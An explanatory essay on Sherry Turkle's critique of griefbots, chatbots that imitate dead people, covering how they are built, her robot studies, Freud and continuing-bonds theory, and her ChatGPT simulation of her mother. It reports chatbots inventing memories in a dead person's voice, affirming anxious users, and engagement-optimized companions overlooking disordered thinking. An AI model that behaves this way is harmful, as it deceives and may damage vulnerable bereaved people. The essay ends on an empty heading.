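# Sherry Turkle on griefbots and AI simulations of the dead

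## How griefbots work and how Turkle came to the subject

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies how people relate to computers. Griefbots are chatbots, voices or avatars that imitate a particular dead person. Turkle argues that they can keep the bereaved from mourning because they make it hard to "let go", as MIT News summarised her remarks in The Guardian. She has made this argument in a documentary, interviews, talks and her book *Artificial Intimacy*, published in September 2026.

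### Making a griefbot

Building a griefbot starts with whatever the dead person left behind. Start-ups use emails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Text messages, letters and social media posts also work. If little survives, a relative can describe in writing how the person talked, what they cared about and how they got on with the family.

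Services use this material differently. Researchers who tried several of them for King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* found that some are closer to a searchable archive than to a conversation. HereAfter AI worked this way, according to 字母榜's *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade. Customers recorded spoken answers to the program's questions while they were alive. When relatives later asked questions of their own, the software played the recording that fitted best, so they heard only words the dead person had really spoken.

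Some early chatbots of the dead could only reply with sentences the person had written. The science writer David Berreby gives a short history of these bots in *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), an article for Scientific American. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched a bot of her late friend Roman Mazurenko that answered each message with the most suitable sentence from a database of his messages. Her team later enabled it to write new sentences in his style.

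That second ability comes from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train the model on billions of words, adjusting it until it is good at predicting which word comes next. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. With no further guidance, the reply sounds like a blend of all the people whose writing was in the training text.

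There are two main ways to make a language model sound like one person. The simpler way is to give it instructions. Suppose the dead man was a retired bus driver called Frank. Before the mourner's first message, the software inserts text that the mourner doesn't see, with instructions to answer as Frank, a description of him, and some of his letters as samples. The model processes this text again for every reply, which makes words that suit Frank more probable. The other way is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on Frank's own messages. This changes the numbers inside the model, so it produces his turns of phrase even without the samples. Fine-tuning generally requires much more of Frank's writing. A service can also search his archive for passages relevant to the mourner's question and give them to the model before it answers.

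Separate programs add a voice and a face to this. A voice-cloning program learns from recordings what makes a voice recognisable and can then read any text aloud in it. An animation program moves the mouth and features of a photograph in time with the sound. Neither program chooses the words. For example, Stacey Wales and two others made an avatar of her brother Chris Pelkey, who was shot dead in Arizona, to address the court at the sentencing of the man who killed him. They did not trust a language model with the script, so Wales wrote it. She told Berreby that it contained what she knew her more forgiving brother would have said, and the judge was visibly taken with the result. A cloned voice can affect listeners powerfully, whoever wrote the words. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes a user, Andy O'Donnell, who cried with relief on hearing an "incredibly accurate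 representation" of his father's voice.

A griefbot is fluent because it was trained to produce probable text, and the same training leads it to make things up. When Frank's letters cover a question, the probable answer may well be the true one. If his daughter asks what he thought of her wedding and no letter mentions it, the model can still draw on patterns in what countless other fathers have said about weddings, and it is more likely to produce a warm, specific answer in Frank's style than no answer. Nothing in the reply shows that it has no basis in the letters. A developer can instruct the model to say when the letters don't contain an answer, but if it does so often, it becomes a poor imitation of a father.

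SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a case from a study at Fudan University in Shanghai. A woman showed a photograph to a griefbot of her grandmother. The reply described a windy day when the woman, as a girl, had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had made it up.

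### Berreby's chatbot of his father

Berreby made a griefbot of his father, who had died twelve years earlier. He used Project December, a service that the video game designer Jason Rohrer created in 2020. He gave it only a dozen or so of his father's emails and letters, and a description of about 100 words that he wrote about his father's personality and relationships.

The first replies were poor. When Berreby asked about its present existence, the bot said it was free of "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years". His father did have Parkinson's, but the phrasing sounded to Berreby like thousands of news stories and nothing like an old man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. Then he asked why his father had always been so selfish. The bot described a poor family, having to fight for a share, and a war. It answered "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive" when Berreby objected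 that street fighting was no model for talking to a wife or child.

He thought this did sound like his father, and that it was a fair point. He came away with more sympathy for his father than usual, and suspected that he had made up his own bitter version of the story to flatter himself. He compared the experience to playing a game, watching a video, ruminating alone and having an imaginary chat with his father, and judged that it had done him no harm and perhaps some good.

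Berreby's father is not known to have said the line that moved him. A model could write something similar about almost any hard man with a violent youth, and it took someone who knew his father, as Berreby did, to find it apt. His case is also a mild test, because he was a journalist on assignment, long past the first shock of loss, and he never mistook the program for anything else.

### Services and users

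Project December and start-ups such as Seance AI offer dedicated griefbot services. Users can also turn any general chatbot into a griefbot by telling it whom to play. People have done this with Replika and Character.ai, which supply fictional companions, and with ChatGPT and Gemini. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that many users prefer companion platforms because they are cheaper and easier to use. One of these users, a man named Anthony, keeps a "memorial companion" of his cousin. Turkle's own chatbot of her mother was ChatGPT playing that role.

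This makes the users hard to count. The Week quotes an estimate from the journal Nature that more than half a dozen platforms offer the service ready-made, and that millions of people use them, according to developers. The developers' figure may be too high because they have a product to sell, but it could also be too low because it leaves out everyone who improvises with a general chatbot.

The dedicated firms are not secure, despite large numbers of users. StoryFile, which made interactive videos, had raised $9.5 million when it filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024. HereAfter was reported to be closing in July 2026. It had charged between $3.99 and $7.99 a month, or $199.99 once, and its customers now had to email the company to ask for their recordings. Eternos renamed itself Uare.ai and announced $10.3 million in new funding in November 2025, but it now markets itself to living creators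 and professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double. 字母榜 remarks that mourners who had put their hopes in such start-ups have had to say goodbye a second time.

### From Tamagotchis to chatbots

Turkle came to the subject through toys. She earned her first degree at Harvard in 1969 and a doctorate there in 1976, trained in sociology and personality psychology, and became a licensed clinical psychologist. At MIT she founded the Initiative on Technology and Self. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) credits her with five decades of research on how technology affects the way people understand themselves.

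In the 1970s Turkle taught at MIT alongside Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching and substituting strings of text to turn users' statements back into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed that students who knew how it worked still wanted to be alone with it. This did not disturb Turkle, who thought they were talking to ELIZA "as if" it were a person, and that it was no more threatening than an interactive diary. Thirty years later, in *Diary*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Turkle (2006) wondered whether she had underestimated the connection.

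Turkle changed her mind because of a new class of object, the relational artifact. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, defines it as a computational object explicitly designed to engage a user in a relationship, and she has since described such objects as ones that "declare their caring intentions". ELIZA was an early example. The first to reach American shops was the Tamagotchi, a craze of 1997. It was a creature on a small screen in a plastic egg that needed feeding, cleaning and amusing, and it died if its owner neglected it. Children had always supplied the feelings of their dolls and teddy bears, which are passive, but a relational artifact makes demands of its own. Turkle calls this a move from projection to engagement.

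She then studied Furbies, furry toys that at first "speak" an invented language and gradually switch to English. Thirty schoolchildren each took one home. Most became attached to the toy and believed they had taught it to talk. When the Furbies began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced thirty children to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then showed each child how Cog tracked their eyes and copied their movements, including the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention. Turkle attributes this to what she calls "Darwinian buttons". She argues that eye contact, or a head that follows someone across the room, triggers a response that evolved for dealing with living creatures. If she is right,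 people can know that a griefbot is software and still respond to it as if it were alive.

Adults also attributed feelings to robots. Paro is a robot seal that turns towards voices and detects whether someone is stroking it gently or roughly. In a Massachusetts nursing home, a 72-year-old woman whose son had broken off contact decided that her Paro was sad too, stroked it, and told it that things were tough out there. She comforted herself by comforting the robot, which, Turkle wrote, "understood nothing".

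She still repeats the finding she drew from these studies: "We nurture what we love, but we love what we nurture." Prompting people to care for an object, even a crude one, is enough to make them attached to it.

Loss and death run through this early work. One owner of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, preferred it to a real dog partly because it would not "die suddenly and make you feel very sad". The case closest to a griefbot is in Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011). Andy, a lonely man in his seventies, had a robot baby doll called My Real Baby, and after three months he renamed it Edith, his ex-wife's name. He told it things he had never said to her and rehearsed a reunion with her, which he sometimes imagined happening after his death. He said it let him get his feelings out. Turkle called the robots "one-half of a good idea" and thought a person working with Andy might supply the other half. She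 was firmer about a 94-year-old widow whose sons disagreed over buying her a Paro. The woman had lost her husband of seventy years five months earlier, and Turkle wrote that she faced "the work of saying good-bye" and that this was no time for robot games.

Turkle based these studies on close observation of small groups, so they can show that such attachments happen but not how common they are. Her own notes also give a reason not to overstate the attachments, because most of the old people chose one of her researchers over a robot when given the choice. She did this work before Kuyda built her bot of Mazurenko, so applying it to griefbots requires an inference. Owners grow attached to a Tamagotchi by responding to its prompts for care, whereas a griefbot's user already loves the person it simulates and does much of the nurturing beforehand, by gathering letters and working out how to describe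 that person. That would probably make the attachment stronger, but the toy studies cannot show whether it does.

Turkle turned her attention to chatbots during the pandemic, when companies began to offer them as a cure for loneliness. She writes in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* that she tried them all and grew more sceptical. At her college reunion in June 2024, she demonstrated a version of ChatGPT with an expressive voice. Seventy-one of her classmates had died in the previous five years, and many of those present had lost partners. She told ChatGPT that she was finding the occasion hard, and its sympathetic reply surprised even her. She spent the rest of the talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone, but over the following days her classmates asked her to help them install ChatGPT.

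Turkle calls what they wanted artificial intimacy, meaning machines that offer friendship, love or care by performing them. Their pretend empathy consists of caring words from a program that feels nothing and has no stake in what happens to the person it addresses. She defines real empathy as putting oneself in another's place, caring about being there, and committing to stay. She warns that people's standards may drop until, in the words of *Artificial Intimacy*, MIT STS's page on the book, "pretend empathy is empathy enough". The book follows the habit of talking to machines from children's first attachments to the way people face death.

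## Why Turkle thinks griefbots obstruct mourning

Turkle's objection to griefbots depends on a view of mourning that she held years before Kuyda built her bot of Mazurenko. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Mourning means taking the lost person into oneself, so that they become part of one's inner life.
2. The mourner does this because the person no longer answers.
3. A griefbot keeps answering.
4. The mourner therefore holds on to something outside, and the inner work does not get done.

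The steps of this argument are reconstructed from brief remarks Turkle made in a film, a talk and two press interviews. The claim about silence is an inference, because a machine that answers would obstruct mourning only if something like it were true.

### What Turkle has said

The film is *Eternal You*, a documentary by the German directors Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck about companies that simulate the dead. It premiered at the Sundance festival on 20 January 2024 (Ornelas, 2024, *“Eternal You” Begs the Question on AI*). Turkle appears as a commentator. Lemire, in *Eternal You Documentary Film Review*, credits her with setting out the film's ethical questions, such as whether the dead would have wanted to be simulated and what companies do with the data they collect. Deccan Herald quotes Turkle calling AI a device that "knows how to trick you" into thinking there is a "there" there.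 For the same reason, she objects to programs that say "I".

In her best-known line in the film, as quoted by Common Good, Turkle says, "Artificial intelligence promises much of what religion does". Solís, in *Sundance film 'Eternal You' examines AI, death and intensity of human grief*, paraphrases her more sharply, as suggesting that the industry promises what religion has been unable to deliver. In the quoted line, she compares the two promises without saying that either has failed. Christianity promises a reunion with the dead but, as Solís remarks, sets no date for it, while Project December offers a conversation immediately for $10.

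Turkle has also asked whether griefbots are a new ritual of mourning or a way of avoiding grief. She leaves the question open, but older rituals suggest a way to answer it. Observant Jews sit shiva for seven days after the burial of a close relative, and by custom say kaddish for a parent for eleven months. Mourners are joined by others who know that the person is dead, and the ritual has a last day. A griefbot has neither of these features unless somebody adds them. One case in the film is more like a ritual than a nightly chat would be, because it was a single arranged event. Jang Ji-sung, a South Korean mother, put on a headset for a television programme and met a virtual version of the seven-year-old daughter she had lost. She said that the meeting gave her a kind of closure and helped her get over nightmares.

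When Turkle spoke to The Guardian in June 2024, she was troubled that with a griefbot, the séance "never has to end". People who visit a medium have to go home afterwards, but a griefbot remains available on their phone. She thought the companies were only partly to blame. MIT News quotes her as calling it "something we are inflicting on ourselves" because the technology is so seductive.

Turkle discussed mourning in a talk on 10 April 2025 at the launch of Advancing Humans with AI, a research programme at the MIT Media Lab (MIT Media Lab, *AHA Symposium 2025*, 2025). The futurist Tracey Follows reported the talk for Forbes, and her text also appears as Connect Speakers Bureau's *The Human Cost Of Talking To Machines*. Follows quotes Turkle's description of grief as "bringing what we have lost, inside ourselves". She then paraphrases Turkle as saying that an avatar of a dead relative might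 prevent the mourner from saying goodbye, and so remove a necessary step.

Turkle also said in the talk that the point of loving is the internal work, and that "there is no internal work if you are alone in the relationship". This applies less well to griefbots. Someone in love with a chatbot is alone in that sense, but so is any widow, whether or not she uses a chatbot, because her husband is dead. Taken literally, the sentence would mean that no one can mourn. Turkle may mean that the internal work draws on a relationship that once existed between two people, and that a machine cannot add to that relationship because it was never part of it.

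Turkle's most direct statement appeared in The Atlantic in February 2026, in an article by Charley Burlock. Burlock wrote that griefbots offer the fantasy of keeping up an external relationship with the dead, and Turkle told her that "in holding on, we can't make them part of ourselves", as quoted in SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?*. This is a stronger claim than the one Follows reported ten months earlier, that an avatar might prevent a goodbye, which allows that some users could still mourn well. If using a griefbot counts as holding on, the later claim implies that none of them could.

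### Freud and the things mourners keep

The idea of taking the dead into oneself, called internalisation, comes from psychoanalysis. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?*, Turkle (2004) credits Sigmund Freud's 1917 essay "Mourning and Melancholia" with opening psychoanalysis to the question of how people "take lost objects and internalize them". ("Objects" here usually means people.) She does not name Freud in the remarks on griefbots quoted above. Applying his essay to griefbots is therefore an inference, but a small one, because her wording in 2025 and 2026 closely resembles her earlier writing about him.

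Freud's essay describes mourning slightly differently. The mourner learns from reality that the loved person no longer exists and that the attachment must be given up, but resists. Some resist so strongly that they turn away from reality for a time and cling to the person in a kind of wishful hallucination. Normally the mourner comes to accept reality, but only bit by bit and with great effort. As each memory and expectation tied to the person comes up, the mourner faces the fact that the person is gone, and the attachment weakens a little, until the mourner is free to love someone else.

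This gives the best support for the claim that silence matters. A widower hears some gossip, thinks of telling his wife, and remembers that he can't. In Freud's terms, reality has contradicted one of his expectations, and this will happen hundreds of times. With a griefbot on his phone, he can tell her the gossip and get a reply in her style. That partly meets his expectation, which may be just as strong the next day.

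But in the 1917 essay, the melancholic, whose grief has gone wrong, takes the lost person in, while the mourner detaches. According to No Subject's *Lost Object*, a melancholic does not recognise the loss, and the lost person goes on existing silently inside. Freud revised this in *The Ego and the Id* (1923), suggesting that people may be able to give someone up only by taking them in. Melanie Klein went further in 1940 and described mourning as rebuilding the lost person within oneself. So Turkle's view of mourning owes more to these later works than to the essay she cites. This matters because the strongest objection to her argument was aimed at the earlier Freud.

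In an essay in *Evocative Objects* about the things people keep, Turkle (2011) describes what she thinks finished mourning looks like. She takes an example from the writer Joan Didion, who could not throw away her dead husband's shoes because she was convinced he might need them. Citing Freud, Turkle says that the lost husband in time comes to have "a full internal representation", and that only then can the widow part with the shoes, which have "served a transitional role". The term "transitional" comes from the paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who called a small child's blanket or teddy bear a transitional object. It stands in for the mother while the child learns to manage without her, and the child eventually leaves it behind.

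Other mourners in the book use objects in a similar way. Olivia Daste packed her dead grandmother's suitcase with a sweater, a handkerchief and a teacup, but was then afraid to open it. Two years later she held the sweater to her face and found that she no longer needed to do so. Mr. B., a novelist and a patient of the psychotherapist Susan Pollak, could not mourn his father until he went back to a bakery from his childhood for the half-moon cookies his father used to buy. Fresh ones tasted wrong because the family had only been able to afford day-old cookies, so he waited a day. After that he could talk to his children about their grandfather and think with some sympathy about his father's drinking, and he began a new novel.

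Turkle did something similar herself. Her mother died when she was nineteen. When Turkle's daughter was getting married and wanted to wear something of her grandmother's, Turkle had only a pair of earrings, which she thought awful. She bought another pair that her mother would have loved. She "did not pretend they had been hers", and told her daughter that they represented her grandmother.

Turkle, then, doesn't think mourners should do without props. But if a widow can keep a pair of shoes through the worst months and then give them to a charity shop, why couldn't she use a griefbot for a while and then stop?

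In 2004, Turkle asked whether relational artifacts could be transitional objects. She wrote that older toys could because children projected meanings onto them, whereas a robot doll that cries "Hug me!" supplies some of the meaning itself. She was writing about toys, but the same point applies to griefbots. The shoes Didion kept after her husband's death did nothing, so everything she felt about them came from her. Mr. B.'s cookies brought back his father's generosity and drinking because Mr. B. did the remembering. A griefbot of his father would have talked, and he might have spent the time listening to it instead of remembering.

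In the same article she borrows an idea from another psychoanalyst, Heinz Kohut. Kohut thought that people with a fragile sense of self may treat another person as a part of themselves, perfectly in tune with their moods, but that the other person always disappoints them in the end. Turkle suggests that a machine which seems alive and never disappoints might suit such people better than a human being. For a mourner this would be a loss, because a simulated father who always says the right thing, though easier to have around than the real one was, isn't the man the mourner needs to internalize.

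These arguments make her position coherent, but they are mostly interpretation. In the stories of mourning in *Evocative Objects*, objects helped the mourners, but none of the stories compares an object that answers with one that doesn't. A griefbot also doesn't have to be flattering. The one Berreby made of his father defended its own selfishness.

### Continuing bonds

Many grief researchers would reject the idea that the bereaved need to "let go". In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman challenged the belief, which they traced largely to Freud, that healthy mourning ends when the survivor gives up the attachment. They argued that a lasting relationship with the dead can be a healthy part of mourning. In a study Silverman and Nickman had worked on, many children who had lost a parent talked to the parent, dreamed about them, felt watched by them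 or kept their belongings, and this did not look like illness. Klass had spent years with a self-help group for bereaved parents, who were not trying to detach themselves from their children. He also wrote about Japan, where families make offerings to their ancestors at a household altar and tell them the news.

Freud seems to have felt this himself. His daughter Sophie died in 1920. Nine years later he wrote to a friend who had lost a son that we never find a substitute for someone we have lost. He added that this is as it should be, because it is the only way to keep up a love we don't want to give up.

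The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler used the idea in 2022 to defend chatbots of the dead. They point out that people have always grieved with the help of technology, from shrines to photographs and saved voicemails. They say a bereaved person loses, among other things, shared "habits of intimacy", such as talking over the day, teasing, or asking for advice and being calmed down. The survivor still has these habits but nobody to practise them with, which is one reason grief is so disorienting. Krueger and Osler argue that, for some people, a chatbot could keep a few of these habits going and so help to regulate grief and sustain the bond. They accept that some misgivings about the technology are well founded.

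Much of this is compatible with what Turkle says, though it appears to contradict her directly. A mourner who internalises the dead person also keeps a lasting bond with them. When Daste no longer needed the sweater, she felt closer to her grandmother and wrote that the two of them were together in Bordeaux with "all the time in the world". Klass and his colleagues could have used Daste as an example. Their objection refutes the view that mourners should end the attachment, which is roughly Freud's view in 1917. Turkle is wrong if that is what she means by "let go", but her other writing suggests she means giving up the idea that the dead person is still out there and can be reached.

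Both sides want the mourner to form this inner bond, but they disagree about whether a griefbot helps it form or takes its place. The bioethicist Craig Klugman describes healthy grieving much as Turkle does, as a move from interacting with the person to interacting with a "mental representation" of them. SevenPonds explains the theory behind griefbots in the same terms, saying they are supposed to ease that move, especially in the first months.

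The difference lies in who makes up the dead person's side of the conversation. *My Mother the Griefbot*, in The Common Reader, describes its writer's fondness for old television detectives who still talk to their dead wives. She intends to go on talking to her husband if she is widowed, and sees no need to turn him into a bot. When she asks him something, she will have to work out what he would have said from what she knows about him. The families at Japanese altars also provide their ancestors' replies themselves, or do without. If this effort is what builds the inner figure, a program that writes the replies does the work the mourner needed to do. This suggests a more exact version of the claim about silence, which is that mourners can talk to the dead as much as they like, and even feel answered, as long as no new words come from outside.

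A mourner who reads a griefbot's reply and thinks "he would never have said that," however, is consulting the inner figure, and perhaps making it sharper. Berreby did this throughout his experiment. Mourners who have stopped checking the replies are less likely to do it, and a very good imitation gives them little reason to check. People also bring different attitudes to the same software. In *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) studied press reports on users and interviewed potential users to understand the psychology behind their different attitudes towards griefbots and responses to loss.

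The continuing-bonds objection therefore weakens Turkle's claim without refuting it. It shows that talking to the dead, even for years, is not a sign of failed mourning, so she can't infer harm from the fact that people keep doing it. But it gives no reason to think that griefbots are harmless. To support her claim, Turkle would need evidence that users become less able to call the dead person to mind without the machine. Until she has it, the cautious "might" she used in 2025 is easier to defend than the "can't" she used in 2026.

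### Justin Harrison's case for ending grief

Krueger and Osler share Turkle's assumption that mourning is worth doing, but Justin Harrison does not. He believes that griefbot technology can eventually eliminate grief. His company, You, Only Virtual (YOV), which he founded in 2020, sells a griefbot called a "Versona" (short for virtual persona) and promises customers they will "Never Have to Say Goodbye".

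Harrison's reasons are personal. As a child he had an unusually close, co-dependent relationship with his mother, according to Briefly's *Can Deadbots Make Grief Obsolete?*, a summary of Burlock's article. He had also seen her grieve for a long time after her own mother died, and was determined never to be incapacitated by grief like that. In 2022 he got a call saying his mother would probably die within a day. He flew to Singapore anyway to present his start-up, and learned of her death while over the Pacific. He planned no funeral and felt no overwhelming sorrow. SevenPonds adds that in building YOV he was trying not to lose the version of himself that existed in relation to her.

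Harrison could accept almost every step of Turkle's argument. He agrees that the griefbot keeps answering and that the mourner holds on, but he counts both as benefits. He disagrees with her about whether the inner work is needed. If a son can still talk to something close enough to his mother, why should he go through a painful process meant to help him manage without her?

Grief can be disabling, and psychiatrists now recognise prolonged grief as a disorder. Turkle thinks mourning is necessary because of its result, a person whom the mourner carries within and can't lose again. She values the pain only as a way to reach that result, though her view can sound like a claim that suffering is good for people. By comparison, Harrison's version of his mother will last only as long as his company does, a problem HereAfter's customers have already faced.

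Harrison's own calm is weak evidence for his product, because he has a commercial interest in it and may simply be someone who copes well. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues followed older Americans from before their spouses died and found that nearly half showed little depression at any point, without any griefbot. Since this is so common, Harrison can't credit his calm to the software. The finding also slightly weakens Turkle's case, because it means that a mourner who doesn't appear to suffer has not necessarily avoided mourning.

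Harrison's business plans support Turkle's case more than his story weakens it. He told Burlock that he was considering showing non-paying users a short advertisement before they could talk to their Versona, and having the bots put targeted advertisements into the conversation. Alex Quinn, who runs StoryFile's parent company, told the American broadcaster NPR that he was interested in training bots to "probe for information" that could be sold to advertisers. Turkle's argument is about the mourner's mind, and it would apply even to a griefbot that a charity gave away. But a company that depends on advertising earns more the longer its customers keep talking, so it has little reason to help them stop needing the bot.

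## Turkle's chatbot of her mother and the limits of simulation

The Financial Times lists the life stages covered in *Artificial Intimacy*, ending with death. The book's complaint about grief is part of a broader one about the habits chatbots teach people, which Turkle's website says include "deny grief", avoiding risk and sidestepping difficult conversations. Turkle also tried a griefbot that simulated her mother, Harriet, who had herself avoided a difficult conversation.

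### The Harriet chatbot

Harriet Turkle hid her cancer from her daughter and died in 1968, when Turkle was at college. The two had begun to grow apart and never had the chance to reconcile. More than fifty years later, as Jimmy So recounts in The New Republic, Turkle's research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's 2021 memoir, *The Empathy Diaries*, and told it to play Harriet.

The chatbot now had the family's stories. It could mention the summers on the New York seashore at Rockaway, a photograph of Turkle that had won a baby beauty contest in Brooklyn, and the Christmas lights that mother and daughter went to see although they were Jewish. When Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, it described a quiet, warm morning by the sea.

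According to So, the answers sounded false, with too much sentiment and too many clichés, and Turkle never doubted that a program was producing them. But she could not look away from the screen, and she kept asking "Harriet" very personal questions, including why she had left Turkle's father.

Turkle was drawn to the chatbot even though she knew what it was. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, his review of the book, Gleick retells an earlier case. Weizenbaum's secretary, like his students, wanted to be alone with ELIZA although she knew how it worked. Weizenbaum concluded that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Turkle's case is odder because she believed nothing false about the program and thought its writing was bad. If the chatbot could draw in someone who had studied such attachments for decades, a notice saying "this is an AI" probably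 won't do much to protect a recent widow.

Turkle couldn't look away from the chatbot, but that doesn't mean it harmed her. Her mother had been dead for half a century, so the episode can't show whether a griefbot interferes with mourning a recent death. It is also the experience of one person, a critic of chatbots with a professional interest in what would happen. Turkle may have been drawn more by the chance to ask questions than by the answers. Harriet's secrecy had left her daughter with questions, and for the first time since 1968 something replied to them in Harriet's name. This is a guess, but it would explain why poor answers didn't put Turkle off.

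### A mother made from her daughter's book

The chatbot could tell Turkle little about Harriet beyond Turkle's own version of her. This is an inference from how the research associate made the chatbot, not a conclusion quoted from Turkle.

In *The Empathy Diaries*, Turkle writes that as a child she was not allowed to mention her father. When she found him as an adult, he told her that he had carried out psychological experiments on her when she was a baby, which she took to be the reason her mother left. A chatbot working from the memoir could repeat this explanation in Harriet's voice or make up another, but Turkle would not learn anything from Harriet either way.

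Harriet's illness raises a similar problem. She kept her cancer secret, and the secrecy shaped the end of her relationship with Turkle. The chatbot had information about the cancer from the memoir, but none of Harriet's reasons for hiding it. It also had material about decades that Harriet did not live to see, including what Turkle came to think of her. Any reconciliation it offered would have drawn on Turkle's side of the story.

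Where the memoir gave no answer, the model had to draw on other people's writing. The sea may have come from Rockaway, but many writers have described heaven as warm and quiet. Jeannette Cooperman, reviewing the book for The Common Reader, quotes Turkle on the "golden rule" of chatbots: "If presented with anxiety, assuage it and affirm the user." A daughter who asks whether her dead mother is safe is anxious, and the chatbot reassured her. Turkle also writes that chatbots "provide mirrors rather than relationships", which was unusually literal for the Harriet chatbot because Turkle had written the memoir it was based on.

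A better source would have helped. Harriet's letters, if enough existed, might have contained things her daughter didn't know, although Turkle could have learned those by reading the letters. A griefbot adds new sentences to an archive. Berreby benefited from the new sentences in his father's style because one of them struck him as apt. The sentences from Turkle's chatbot struck her as wrong, which suggests that she had a clear enough sense of her mother to judge them. In her own terms, she had internalised Harriet long before.

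### No body, no stake and no "I"

Turkle's case against simulated relationships is older than the Harriet chatbot and covers every program that offers care. Part of her argument is that machines lack human experience. In Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she says that chatbots "haven't lived a human life", have no bodies and don't fear illness or death. In a New York Times essay quoted by MIT News, she wrote that machines "have not known the arc of a human life" and that their conversations about life "occupy the realm of the as-if".

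This objection concerns a program's standing to speak about loss, so it would hold even if everything the program said were accurate. A friend who has buried her own mother can say that it gets easier, and mean that it did for her. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, and the sentence may well be true, but the chatbot has no experience of its own to report. Even a young doctor who has never lost anybody can comfort a widow in a way the chatbot can't, because he will lose people too and knows that he is going to die. Turkle worries about what happens to people who stop noticing this difference: "We diminish as the seeming empathy of the machine increases."

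A griefbot makes this problem worse because it speaks as someone who has died. Harriet had a body, and her illness affected how she treated her daughter. The program described a peaceful morning after death without ever having been ill or alive.

Turkle also objects that a chatbot has no stake in the person it is talking to. In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she said that after your best conversation ever with ChatGPT, "it doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself". She had used almost the same pair of examples three years earlier. The danger is practical as well as moral. In the book, as Cooperman quotes it, she says that the chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm", overlooking paranoia and disordered thinking while trying to be empathetic.

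Loving words also mean less from a griefbot because it has nothing at stake. If Harriet had left a letter saying she was proud of her daughter, it would record what a real woman once felt. The chatbot can produce the same sentence although it feels no pride and Harriet may never have felt any. This may explain why Turkle can reject griefbots but welcome the shoes, sweaters and cookies of *Evocative Objects*, which can't care about the mourner either but don't simulate caring.

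In Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), Turkle acknowledges that many people find pretend empathy satisfying even though they know it isn't authentic. She sees this as part of the problem, though a defender of griefbots could cite it as evidence that they work. In a passage of the book quoted in MIT News' *Why Confiding Your Woes to a Robot Isn’t Going to Help*, she writes that people find it relaxing to talk to a chatbot "because the real slips away". For a mourner, the reality that slips away is the death. Andrew McDiarmid, in a review quoted on her website, says she admits that sometimes the only advantage the real has over simulations is that it is real. Her position is a demanding one for the bereaved, such as a new widow facing an empty house.

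In her best-known complaint, Turkle writes in the book that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception", and she calls this the original sin of artificial intimacy. In her view, a chatbot's "I" refers to nobody. When the chatbot is a griefbot, the "I" also stands for a particular person who can no longer correct it. If the Harriet chatbot says "I left your father because...", it attributes a motive to a woman who did leave him, perhaps for a different reason.

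Turkle thinks a chatbot's "I" can be deceptive even when users know they are talking to a machine, because their feelings respond anyway. Follows paraphrases this view in the report that Connect Speakers Bureau reproduces, and it is much like Turkle's explanation of the children's behaviour with Cog. On this account, the "I" works like an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after you have measured them. That fits Turkle's own behaviour in front of the screen, but it fits her earlier research less neatly, because a woman in a nursing home tried to console Paro, a robot seal that never speaks. Removing the pronoun would take away one trigger for attachment and leave others, such as a familiar voice or a moving face.

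### What Turkle asks of designers

At the MIT Media Lab in April 2025, Turkle told designers, "Don't make products that pretend to be a person", as quoted by Connect Speakers Bureau. Taken literally, this rule excludes all griefbots, since their purpose is to pretend to be a person. A service like HereAfter, which only played back recordings, could arguably pass, because the person saying "I" in them was the person the relatives wanted to hear.

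The rule would have to apply to more than the griefbot companies. Turkle's associate made the Harriet chatbot with ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, so ChatGPT's developer would have had to stop it from playing dead people. To satisfy Turkle fully, the developer would also have had to stop ChatGPT from saying "I" as itself. In an October 2026 interview with Steven Levy of Wired, summarised in MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, Turkle said that during her research she had seen chatbots with human-like features become "dangerously enmeshed" with people.

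Turkle is even stricter about children, who she thinks should not use relational AI at all. In the book she describes an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China on the same phone he uses for ChatGPT. He thinks of both his grandparents and ChatGPT as personalities he can reach by phone. If one of his grandparents died and the family set up a griefbot, his experience of the calls could stay almost the same. Turkle doesn't make this point in the passage Cooperman describes, but it makes her rule about children easier to understand.

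In the same talk, she proposed a test for AI therapists that would also suit griefbots. The test is whether the product helps people develop "greater internal structure and resiliency" or they only learn to act as if they were doing better. She added that the first three weeks may not be the truest indicator of how a machine will change someone over time. So if a widower sleeps better after two weeks with a griefbot, that doesn't show that it is good for him. By the same standard, Turkle's fascination with the Harriet chatbot doesn't show that griefbots do lasting damage.

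### Speaking about the dead instead of as them

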